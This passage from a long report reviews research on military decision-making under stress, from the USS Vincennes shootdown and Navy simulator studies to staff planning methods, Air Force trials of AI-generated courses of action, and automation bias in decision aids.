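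Roberts describes a possible explanation for the wrong number. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain who studied the case for a master's thesis, argued that the system had swapped the airliner's track number with that of a descending American A-6 attack aircraft. The crew would then have read real data about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support. The system changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. At 6:52, about two minutes before the captain fired, an operator called up track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That is close to the speed the crew reported, although this aircraft was at 11,900 feet. The inquiry concluded that no such mix-up had occurred.

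Roberts reports that other critics, the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles, blamed "an overeager captain" and panicked sailors, and accused the Navy of a cover-up. They found that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters, and that other sailors called it the "Robo-cruiser" because it seemed to be looking for trouble. Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles does not fit well with overeagerness, at least towards the aircraft. The criticism applies better to the gun battle, which took up much of his attention and made an approaching aircraft look like part of an attack. If Rogers could have avoided that battle, the most important decision came before the airliner took off.

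The false report could have started with a swapped track number or a mistaken reading, and expectation is a good explanation for why nobody checked it. Stress probably made checking less likely, but a calm crew could have made the same mistakes with those displays. Knowing the correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that this fact alone would have decided the outcome, while General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal.

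The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft at about 11,000 feet, and its captain judged it not to be a threat. The Sides was not in the gun battle, so its crew was probably under less stress. But the aircraft was also not heading for the Sides, which made it easier to judge correctly.

### What the Navy found in its simulator

After the attack on the Stark and the loss of the airliner, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In its first tests, ten teams defended a simulated cruiser in the Persian Gulf, and observers counted 148 errors (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993, *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*). The most common was losing track of the overall situation (33), followed by failing to act on messages from teammates (21) and being slow to notice or respond to an important contact (15).

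In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile, sometimes while giving orders about it. This makes a track-number mix-up on the Vincennes more plausible, because sailors confused the numbers even when they were not under fire.

The teams also rarely used unusual ways to test a pilot's intentions. Only one team turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft would change course to follow. This looks like the rigid reliance on familiar responses that some psychologists predict, but the rules did not require the manoeuvre, and the teams might have skipped it when calm too.

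Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly report a more controlled experiment with 12 experienced officers, who worked in pairs as captain and tactical action officer. Navy personnel working for the researchers played the rest of the team, so that differences in support would not affect results. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 important contacts in each. On average, the officers carried out only half of the actions their rules of engagement required. The researchers counted an average of 14 errors (range 9 to 22) serious enough to risk lives or major political embarrassment.

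Most of these errors were omissions. The officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft or how it had responded, and they confused one contact with another. Some stopped treating an aircraft as a threat once it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it could still hit them with a missile. Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the limits of attention and working memory. They also warn that an aircraft flying straight at the ship can cause "task fixation", in which the officers neglect everything else. Officers can also hold on to a judgement for too long. Morrison and colleagues describe simulator teams that kept to their first view of an aircraft.

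The programme's tests cannot show how far stress increases errors. The researchers made scenarios harder by adding contacts and making the evidence more ambiguous, but they had no calm version with the same workload. An officer under no stress might also lose track of 14 aircraft. Some of the mistakes in the first tests probably came from unfamiliar equipment, since the teams seemed to improve over the scenarios.

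### Null results, and how far the laboratory resembles combat

A later TADMUS experiment did compare two levels of stress. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed results from six five-person teams of students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Each team faced one high-stress and one low-stress scenario. Some teams then practised anticipating one another's needs and helping overloaded teammates, after which every team faced another scenario of each kind. The training significantly affected team performance, but there was no conclusive evidence that the level of stress did.

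Six teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the high-stress scenarios may not have been stressful enough. But Green's result is consistent with the University of Melbourne experiment, in which stress alone made little or no difference to the quality of people's decisions. Both suggest that people can often make up for mild stress, at least for a short time.

Stress can also make people more receptive to what others tell them. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found this effect in both leaders and other group members. They were testing the theory that decisions become more concentrated at the top of a group under stress, which would lead leaders to listen less. Greater receptiveness is useful when a colleague has noticed something important, but on the Vincennes it may have helped a false report spread.

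None of these experiments produces anything close to the fear of being killed. A student who expects a shock or a mock interview knows that it will soon be over and that nobody will die, while a crew in a war zone may be tired, frightened and under threat for weeks. Real danger could therefore have much larger effects than the meta-analysis found. But combat crews have training and experience that students lack, which could make the effects smaller. The laboratory results are better evidence for the kinds of mistake to expect than for how often crews will make them.

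Accidents involve real danger, but investigators can rarely separate the effects of stress from those of other factors. In March 1989 an Air Ontario airliner took off from Dryden, Canada, with snow and ice on its wings and crashed, killing 24 people. The National Research Council's *Emerging Needs and Opportunities for Human Factors Research* (1995) reports the psychologist Robert Helmreich's conclusion that time pressure and other stressors had quite likely led the pilots to make bad decisions. Nobody can test which of these mattered, because the flight can't be repeated without the time pressure or without the other stress.

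### What this predicts about decision aids

If stress weakens memory and narrows attention, an aid should help most under stress when it reduces how much people have to remember or puts important information where they are already looking. For example, an arrow beside an aircraft's altitude could show whether it was climbing, so nobody would have to remember the last reading. After the airliner's loss, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The arrow's position also matters, because a captain whose attention has narrowed to the gunboats may never look at a small panel to one side.

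Extra alerts and text should further impair attention and judgement. Each message takes attention from something else, and an interrupted officer may forget to finish the previous task. An urgent alert can also give a mistake more influence. The sailor on the Vincennes broke into the voice circuit at every opportunity, and was reportedly yelling by the end, to make sure the officers did not forget the aircraft. This drew the officers' attention to a report that was wrong.

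The TADMUS researchers nevertheless included alerts in the display they later built and tested. An alert can reduce the load on memory if it replaces something the officer would otherwise have to keep track of, such as when an aircraft will come within missile range. It is more likely to hurt if it repeats what the officer already knows or adds another item to check.

Even a useful list of possible responses can narrow a person's choices. In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making* (St. John, 1998), 16 naval officers saw printed snapshots of a display that included such a list. Changing the list changed how the officers chose to respond to aircraft that seemed civilian, but not how threatening they thought the aircraft were. The more experienced officers were affected just as strongly. The experiment did not test stress, but if stress makes people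 consider fewer options, they would be even less likely to think of a response missing from the list.

To test these predictions, researchers would need to try the same aid under calm and stressful conditions, keeping the workload and deadline the same. If the aid helped equally in both conditions, it would still be useful, but this would not be evidence that it makes up for the effects of stress.

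## How staffs plan against the clock

The commander of a brigade or division cannot plan a battle alone, so a staff works out routes, fuel, artillery and timing for thousands of people. The staff prepares one or more candidate plans, called courses of action, and the commander chooses or approves one. The enemy's actions often set the deadline, because a plan finished after the situation has changed may be useless.

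### The method that armies teach

The US Army's Military Decision-Making Process is typical of what officers learn. Schmitt and Klein, in *A Recognitional Planning Model*, list its seven steps:

1. The staff receives a mission from a higher headquarters.
2. It analyses the mission.
3. It develops several courses of action, usually three.
4. It analyses each one, mainly by wargaming it, which means playing it through against what the enemy is most likely to do.
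5. It compares them.
6. The commander approves one.
7. The staff writes the orders.

In the fifth step, officers apply the standard model of choice, using a matrix to rate plans on criteria such as speed and risk. Comparing three plans on five criteria takes 20 judgements, which a staff could make in a few minutes. Developing the plans in enough detail to rate them takes much longer. Mission analysis is slow too. The Army divides it into 17 steps, and the Marine Corps version has 13 steps and nine required outputs.

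Schmitt and Klein drew on studies of Army, Navy and Marine command posts going back to 1995. They report that most staffs ignored the formal process on real operations, and ignored it even in exercises unless someone was checking. Staffs that had to present three courses of action often added two inadequate ones to reach the required number.

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer who became a professor of military science, had similar trouble. In the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021), he recalls that officers who applied what they had learned "never finished in time" and began to doubt themselves.

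The Swedish army's planning process had 21 steps before anyone wrote an order. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("A step towards a prescriptive model of military tactical decision-making"), Thunholm (2000) explains that trainees had to describe at least two things the enemy might do and three plans of their own, each covering the whole battle. Thunholm argues that this left too little time for understanding the situation. The detail was also partly wasted, because each side's moves depend on the other's.

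The formal process is still useful. Thunholm points out that it works as a checklist of lessons from past wars, and that officers who have all learned one method can join any staff without preparation. Schmitt and Klein agree that new staff members need some procedure. A staff that simply drops the official procedure may be faster, but its members no longer share an idea of who does what and when.

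### Planning from a single idea

Schmitt and Klein wanted a procedure that staffs would follow under pressure. Their Recognitional Planning Model, published in 1999, extends the recognition-primed decision from one person to a team. It has four overlapping phases:

1. **Identify the mission and conceptualise a course of action.** Planners do these together, because trying out a solution helps them understand the problem. The commander leads a group of no more than five or six people, who settle on a tentative plan.
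2. **Analyse and operationalise it.** The staff checks that the plan is feasible, for example that there are enough aircraft and supplies, and turns it into tasks and timings for particular units.
3. **Wargame it.** The staff plays the plan against several things the enemy might do. The people who will carry it out take part, so the game is also a rehearsal.
4. **Write the orders.** Much of the material should exist by now, because the staff has been producing it along the way.

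Choosing one plan early lets subordinate units start their own planning sooner. It also lets the staff spend its wargaming time testing that plan against several enemy plans. Playing one friendly plan against three enemy plans takes three games, the same number as playing three friendly plans against one enemy plan, but it teaches the staff more about what the enemy could do.

Planners can return to an earlier phase at any point, and if someone thinks of a better plan, the commander can compare it with the current one. A fatal flaw found late would force the staff to start again with little time left, but Schmitt and Klein argue that developing and abandoning one plan still takes less time than developing several, and that first plans usually needed only adjustment.

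The observers never saw a wargame invalidate a plan, and they think earlier analysis removes the bad ones. But a staff with only one plan has a reason to avoid testing it hard, so some of those games may not have been demanding enough to reveal a flaw.

Schmitt and Klein describe an incident in which four officers in an Army division's planning cell produced a revised order in 35 minutes. The officers saw immediately how the existing plan had to change and corrected inconsistencies as they wrote. Schmitt and Klein do not report how good the order was, so the example is evidence only of speed.

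The model depends heavily on the commander. Schmitt and Klein cite their own 1996 study of a Marine regimental command post, in which the commander came up with better options than the staff in a fraction of the time. Thunholm is less confident that commanders can rely on recognition in war, because combat is rare and even experienced officers seldom have real expertise in leading it. This is a strong objection because it means many commanders lack enough practice with clear feedback, one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting a quick judgement.

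### Thunholm's safeguards

Thunholm's Planning Under Time-pressure model kept the single plan but added steps to stop hurried officers from fixing on their first idea. It is mainly for brigades and divisions.

| Question | Step | What the officers do |
|---|---|---|
| What must we achieve? | 1. Understand the mission | Draw the intended result on a map overlay |
| How could we achieve it? | 2. Assess the situation | Build one picture from old and new information, including what the enemy could do |
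| | 3. Find concepts | Sketch every idea in a few pen strokes, without judging it yet |
| | 4. Define success factors | Turn general lessons of war into conditions for this battle |
| How shall we achieve it? | 5. Develop a plan | Work out one concept in detail |
| | 6. Simulate | Play the plan against one or more enemy responses |
| | 7. Decide | Approve the plan and start its first stage |
| | 8. Prepare orders | Write orders for the first stage and prepare for later decisions |

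In the fourth step, for example, the officers might restate "surprise" as a concealed advance by a mechanised battalion east of a particular lake on a particular day. They can then check whether their plan makes this possible.

Several safeguards bring in people who have not yet committed themselves to an interpretation or a plan. A small separate group interprets the mission without seeing the first interpretation. Someone who did not help write the plan plays the enemy, and another officer may be assigned to challenge the plan. Thunholm also cites research suggesting that setting a problem aside for 5 to 15 minutes can make creative solutions much more likely.

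Thunholm wants to limit how much each officer has to keep in mind, partly because of the Yerkes–Dodson law. The law is weak support, but the evidence that stress reduces working memory supports the same advice.

Under severe time pressure, the staff can drop the separate group, keep the success factors in their heads, and reduce the simulation to thinking aloud. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) also presents a "Quick" version that leaves out the search for concepts. When officers are most hurried, the model therefore loses many of its protections against fixing on one idea.

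### What happened when staffs tried these methods

Thunholm compared division-level planning groups in the Swedish army, some using a variant of the recognitional model and others the army's formal process. Groups using the variant planned about 20% faster, which would cut a six-hour process to five hours. Their plans were also somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while the formal process tended to produce plans that followed doctrinal templates too closely.

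The 2006 presentation summarises two experiments comparing Thunholm's model with the army's. In both, officers decided significantly faster with Thunholm's model. Their decisions were on average no different in quality in the first experiment and better in the second. They were more confident in their decisions and felt less time pressure, although their physical and psychological arousal was no different. They rated Thunholm's model much better for realistic conditions, at 5.1 against 2.7 for the army's.

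These results support dropping the three-plan comparison when time is short, but they don't show how much this affects the quality of plans. Thunholm designed one of the two methods tested. The presentation does not give the scoring method or the number of officers, so the first experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The officers' greater confidence is poor evidence that their plans were better.

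The finding that plans were bolder also needs care. In the 2000 paper, Thunholm proposes six criteria for a good military decision and admits that the choice is subjective:

- how quickly the staff reaches it;
- how clearly it describes the intended result;
- whether it seems credible, feasible and necessary to those who must carry it out;
- how original it is;
- how well it coordinates different weapons and units;
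- how well it uses past experience.

Originality is on the list because an enemy can prepare for a predictable move. This is a good reason to value bold plans, but they can also fail badly, and judges reading a plan on paper cannot be sure whether it will work.

About 90% of the officers committed to a plan before the decision step in Thunholm's model. People therefore seem to plan much as Schmitt and Klein describe, even when following a procedure meant to keep their minds open. The time saved may come mainly from developing fewer plans, and Thunholm's safeguards may add little.

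In 2003 the US Army tried the recognitional model at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, with an improvised brigade staff of retired and serving officers. The officers estimated that the model took at least 30% less time than the formal process, though this was not a timed comparison. They insisted that every round of planning include a pre-mortem, in which planners look for ways their plan could fail. They also felt that they tended to rush through mission analysis to get to a plan.

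That tendency is a serious drawback if a good plan depends on understanding the situation. Eva Jensen studied Swedish command teams and found that how well they turned information into an understanding they could act on, known as sensemaking, mattered more than how much information they had. In an experiment with 29 senior Israeli Air Force commanders, complete information usually improved performance, but field commanders under time pressure did no better with it. A staff short of time may therefore lose less by developing fewer options than by hurrying its analysis.

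A US Army experiment also found that structured procedures led to better-justified analyses, which matters when a commander has to defend a plan to a superior or explain it to allies. This finding does not necessarily favour developing three plans, since a staff can also be systematic when it analyses the situation and looks for faults in a single plan.

Sweden adopted Thunholm's model for its forces. Wallin reports in *Rethinking Military Planning* that the forces use it mainly at lower tactical levels, although Thunholm designed it mainly for larger formations.

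### AI that writes courses of action

In 1999 Schmitt and Klein expected software to help with the mechanical parts of planning, such as allocating resources and writing orders. They thought it unsuitable for generating the course of action because they believed that required creativity. AI tools can now generate courses of action, and the US Air Force has been testing them against officers.

The Air Force calls the tests Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each of the next two sprints, six company teams and one military team built tools over about two weeks.

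The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon to destroy a known target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that developers watched crews work without AI, built tools to help them, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The third, in September 2025, covered longer sequences of actions. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), gives long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases as examples. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part.

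| | Second sprint | Third sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Time with AI | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Under a minute |
| Time without AI | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged workable | On a par with human crews; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool; 48% for people |

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the times for the second sprint in an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that the AI options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can stop the sensor from working. He thought two weeks was too short to build in enough checks and expected people to have to review such plans for the foreseeable future.

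This is compatible with the official finding that the tools were about as accurate as people, because human crews make unworkable plans too. They did so about half the time in the third sprint. The Department of War also says that a single change to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least some of the errors were easy to fix.

The 97% is impressive, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set participants problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, put them under stress and gave them an hour to find solutions. Some participants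 were junior, including one with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

Everyone also received about 20 pages of briefing material before the test, but people often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A staff in a real crisis would need either time for this preparation or a tool that could do it automatically. Weather had caused trouble in the previous sprint, but the organisers' simulation could not fully represent it, so they added bad weather by hand.

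The Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from AI. A plan can also meet every constraint and still be poor, for example because an enemy could easily predict it. The published scores do not show whether the AI plans were as bold as those Thunholm valued.

The third sprint is good evidence that AI can produce workable plans for unfamiliar problems much faster than overloaded operators can. It is weaker evidence that AI would beat experienced staffs at planning operations they know well. Testing that would require experts, familiar missions and judges who did not know who had written each plan.

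In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger trial that linked three tasks: identifying possible targets, choosing suitable forces and generating courses of action. 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes an Air Force captain whose team completed five or six tasks an hour with the tools, compared with one without them. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early data showed much faster decisions but the analysis was still under way.

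Another DASH trial followed, with results announced in September 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Space Force officer leading a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The organisers reported that both services faced similar demands, but did not say what share of plans were workable, so there is no figure to compare with the 97%.

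### Where the time goes

A tool that writes a plan in seconds can save no more than the time people would have spent writing it. In the Kobus study, the experienced Marines spent 3.1 of their 15.7 minutes choosing an action, so an aid that supplied the action instantly would have saved them at most about 20% of their time. The less experienced Marines spent 6.8 of 14.5 minutes choosing, so the aid could have saved them up to 47%. Such an aid would save novices the most time, though they also have the most to gain from working out a plan themselves.

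The same reasoning applies to larger staffs. If creating a plan takes a share *d* of the total time and an aid makes that part *k* times faster, the share of time saved is:

time saved = d × (1 − 1/k)

If drafting takes 30% of the total time (*d* = 30%), an aid that drafts 20 times faster saves 28.5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast one saves only 30%. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. The steps probably differ in length, so nobody can work out *d* from that number, but the other 12 involve plenty of work that the third sprint did not time.

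Figures for complete tasks are therefore more informative than drafting times. Five or six tasks an hour is 10 to 12 minutes each. If the tools in the May trial took about a minute to produce a plan, as in the third DASH sprint, most of that time went on something else. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's AI agents, claims a 36% cut in planning time and promises results from a project with two US military commands. A vendor's claim is poor evidence, but 36% is a more plausible saving for a whole planning process than the 90% that Ohlund gives for generating recommendations.

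AI can also create new work. In the second DASH sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to get through one problem. The staff would need software to narrow the list, and the result would depend on how well that software ranked the solutions.

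Ohlund sees the large number of options as an advantage, because a commander can switch plans as the situation develops. A bomber might have several possible routes, for example, each needing different support. That flexibility is a better argument for AI-generated options than the hope of finding the perfect plan at the start. Staffs have usually lacked the time to prepare three serious alternatives, and a spare plan is valuable when the enemy blocks the first. But someone still has to keep the spare plans up to date and recognise when to use one.

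### Reading a plan and making one

Schmitt and Klein argue that one of the main benefits of planning is what the planners learn. In a large headquarters, one section may write an outline plan, a second turn it into orders and a third carry them out. Schmitt and Klein found that much of the planners' understanding disappeared at each handover. The people carrying out the plan often ignored the documents they received, because they did not know the reasoning behind them.

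When AI writes a plan, the plan begins with a handover of this kind, and no human planner has worked through the reasoning beforehand. Thunholm gives a related reason for commanders to lead the early steps in person. A commander who receives a staff's interpretation of the mission over a computer link may not fully understand what the staff meant. Thunholm also thinks commanders need to believe strongly in a plan to carry it through setbacks, and that belief may be harder to form if they only approved the plan.

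Making a plan does not guarantee that people understand the problem. The operators in the third DASH sprint made their own plans, and fewer than half were workable. They were trying to remember too much unfamiliar material. A sound draft could have let them concentrate on what the enemy might do. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. People who have to supply the remaining 20% still do some of the planning themselves.

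Wargaming may also teach officers much of what they would have learned by writing the plan. Schmitt and Klein describe it as a way to learn about a plan and rehearse it, and a staff can wargame a plan it did not write. The study of 747 pilots suggests that people using an aid can keep their understanding if they stay mentally involved.

None of this evidence compares people who made a plan with people who received the same one. The workload data from the DASH trials can't resolve the question either. Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH at the research laboratory, says in Edwards's report that a well-designed combination of people and machines can free up mental resources, but an officer with a lighter workload may be thinking harder about the enemy or simply thinking less.

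To test this directly, organisers could give some staffs an AI draft and have others write their own, allowing both groups the same total time. They could then take the AI away, introduce an enemy move that neither group expected, and score how well each group changed its plan. If the staffs with the draft did as well or better, commanders would have good reason to let AI write the first version.

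How well a staff understands a plan drafted faster may depend on what the headquarters does with the time it saves. A staff that gets a draft 18 minutes early can use those minutes to wargame it, and may understand the plan better than if it had spent them writing. If the commander issues the order 18 minutes earlier instead, the staff will learn the plan's weaknesses while carrying it out.

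## Aids that show information and aids that recommend an answer

An officer watching an unidentified aircraft approach a ship has far less time than a planning staff, perhaps only two minutes. An aid can show the officer what the aircraft is doing, or it can recommend a response. Researchers call the first kind of aid a status display. They call the second kind a command display if it gives no reasons for its recommendation.

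### One aircraft, two designs

After the loss of the Iranian airliner, the Navy's TADMUS programme built a display for cases such as an aircraft that takes off from a coastal airfield, turns towards a warship and does not answer the radio. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the display panel by panel.

One panel gives the aircraft's current speed, altitude and range. Another plots where it has been, so the captain can see at a glance whether it has climbed or descended, and shows the reach of its weapons and the ship's. Below that, a row of bars shows the earliest and latest range at which each planned response would work, with a pointer that moves as the aircraft gets closer. A further panel lists the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, and what the captain would have to assume to accept either view.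 For example, treating the aircraft as a threat may mean assuming that it carries a weapon, which the captain could check by sending a friendly jet to look.

The table compares this display with an imaginary aid that only recommends.

| | With the Navy's display | With an aid that only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the aircraft | The captain sees it in a list of contacts ranked by priority | The captain receives an alert |
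| Judging what it is | The captain sees its movements over time and compares them with what attackers usually do | The captain sees the label "hostile" |
| Checking the judgement | The captain reads the evidence for and against | The captain has to find the data behind the label |
| Choosing a response | The captain sees which responses would still work and picks one | The captain accepts or refuses "engage" |
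| What the captain can skip | Remembering earlier readings, recalling standing orders, asking the crew for data | Everything except the final yes or no |

The recommendation is quicker for a captain who accepts it, but one who wants to check it has to work backwards from the proposed action to the reasons for it. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes the same problem for pilots who have to divert to another airport. They normally establish the facts, find nearby airports, weigh the advantages and disadvantages, and then choose. An aid built around a recommendation proposes an airport first and helps the pilot evaluate it afterwards.

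The Navy's designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so they chose not to filter the data or process it heavily. Officers who tried early versions had said they wanted the raw data when deciding whether to fire. The finished display still rated each aircraft as a threat or a non-threat, ranked the contacts and prompted officers to act. It differed from a command display mainly in showing the evidence next to the answer.

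### How the display performed

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version in a simulated operations room with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team went through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual equipment and two with the display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios included many contacts in a short time, many of them with unclear intentions.

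At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts with the display than without it at the early and middle checks. The results differed little at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then.

The teams also took significantly more defensive actions in time against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar, which a pilot may see as a provocation. Several of the experts argued that a team with a clear picture of the situation might be right to hold off on both. If so, the number of warnings is a poor measure of performance. Still, there was no sign that noticing threats sooner made the teams more aggressive.

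The teams' messages are the best evidence that the display itself caused the improvement. In about a fifth of them, team members were trying to clear something up. With the display, a smaller share of these clarifying messages concerned speed, altitude and electronic signals, which it showed. Questions about how aircraft had responded to warnings, which it did not show, were as common as before. Extra effort by officers using new equipment would not explain this difference.

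Observers checked each minute whether officers were looking at the display, and they were in about two-thirds of the checks. Officers found the graphical panels easy to use and the text-heavy ones harder, especially the list of alerts. They disliked a panel of coloured squares that showed how well an aircraft matched a known threat, and the designers later removed it. The designers had built it specifically for feature matching, the officers' main way of assessing a situation, so a good theory of how people decide is evidently not enough to produce a panel they will use.

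The revised version has an arrow showing whether each aircraft is climbing or descending, which the consoles on the Vincennes lacked.

Eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers who tested the display had also helped to develop it. They could not separate the effects of the individual panels. They also did not test what happened when the display's threat rating was wrong, although the officers asked for a way to override it. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, wrote that much work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

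The experiment supports Klein's prediction that aids to situation awareness would help. It could not test his prediction about aids that propose options, because no team had one.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

To compare the two designs fairly, researchers have to test both and make each wrong some of the time. Crocoll and Coury did this in 1990 with a simulated air defence task where people identified targets and decided whether to engage them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, report that the aid's mistakes did more harm when it recommended an identification than when it only gave information about the target.

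Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made a similar comparison in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the tail can require roughly the opposite response to ice on the wings, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is may make things worse. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid.

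Parasuraman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in which people chose the most dangerous enemy unit in a simulated battle and a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, without recommending one. The other aids recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing the best three, or naming only the best. The recommendations were right 80% of the time in some conditions and 60% in others.

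| Aid | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Icing: status display | Better than no aid | Worse than no aid |
| Icing: command display | Better than no aid | Worse than no aid, with a larger loss |
| Targeting: list of pairings with facts | More accurate | No comparable loss |
| Targeting: ranking, best three or single best | More accurate still, and faster | Much less accurate |

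The icing results show that a status display does not protect users from bad data, which also misled the crew of the USS Gettysburg. Pilots with a wrong display did worse than pilots with no display. Wrong information did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar, probably because the pilots had less experience to check it against.

In the targeting experiment, a ranked list of every pairing misled people just as the single answer did. The list showed every option, so the harm must have come from the order. Ranking therefore acted as a recommendation, though designers may think of it as a way of organising information. The Navy's display also ranked contacts and may have had the same weakness.

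Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do themselves. Someone given a list of facts has to judge how good each option is, and may notice that a fact looks wrong. People can skip that work when the aid ranks the options for them, but they may also stop looking for options it left out.

Wrong recommendations did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. People had less reason to doubt the more accurate aid, so they were less prepared for its mistakes. Making an aid more accurate therefore reduces its errors but can make people less likely to catch each one.

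A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found a similar trade-off across 18 experiments. As automation did more of the work, people performed better in routine conditions but worse when it failed, and they had less situation awareness. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The experiments used much simpler systems than current AI models, so they are a better guide to how people respond when an aid fails than to how often it will fail.

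### Automation bias

Part of this harm comes from automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A captain makes the first kind of error by firing on an airliner because an aid labeled it hostile, and the second by never looking at an attacking aircraft because the aid put it at the bottom of its priority list.

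Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because nothing prompts an officer to look for a problem when no warning appears. Displays can also lead to these errors. The Navy's designers added the priority list after officers in earlier tests had overlooked important contacts, and they expected officers to check it for anything they had missed. This check works only while the list is right, and an officer who comes to trust the list may stop scanning the rest of the screen.

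A person who makes a mistake with an aid might have made the same mistake alone, so the mistake does not necessarily mean they are biased. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice), and defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. How often people agree with an aid does not measure this. Someone who accepts all the advice of an aid that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time without using any judgement.

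Researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice, which reveals who changed their mind and whether they were right to. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in more than one step. The method is sound, but it may underestimate bias toward the machine's answer in an operations room, where an officer may see that answer before forming a view. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the results provide little evidence about experienced crews.

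Officers might resist automation bias better if they knew more about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

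This suggests that a short introductory course could leave officers more trusting than no course would. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured participants' existing knowledge rather than training them. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, and members of the public, unlike officers, have not spent years learning to identify aircraft.

### Whether explanations help

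When a machine explains its answer, the explanation can help people spot bad reasoning instead of trusting the answer blindly. Language models can write fluent explanations, but these may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each person read a description of a student or a worker and predicted whether the student would pass a course or the worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

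Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for a persuasive explanation. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone.

When the researchers looked separately at right and wrong predictions, they found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result would explain why accuracy did not improve. Following an aid more often should usually help when it is right 70% of the time. Accuracy would stay level only if reliance on wrong predictions rose about 2.3 times as much as reliance on right ones (0.7 ÷ 0.3).

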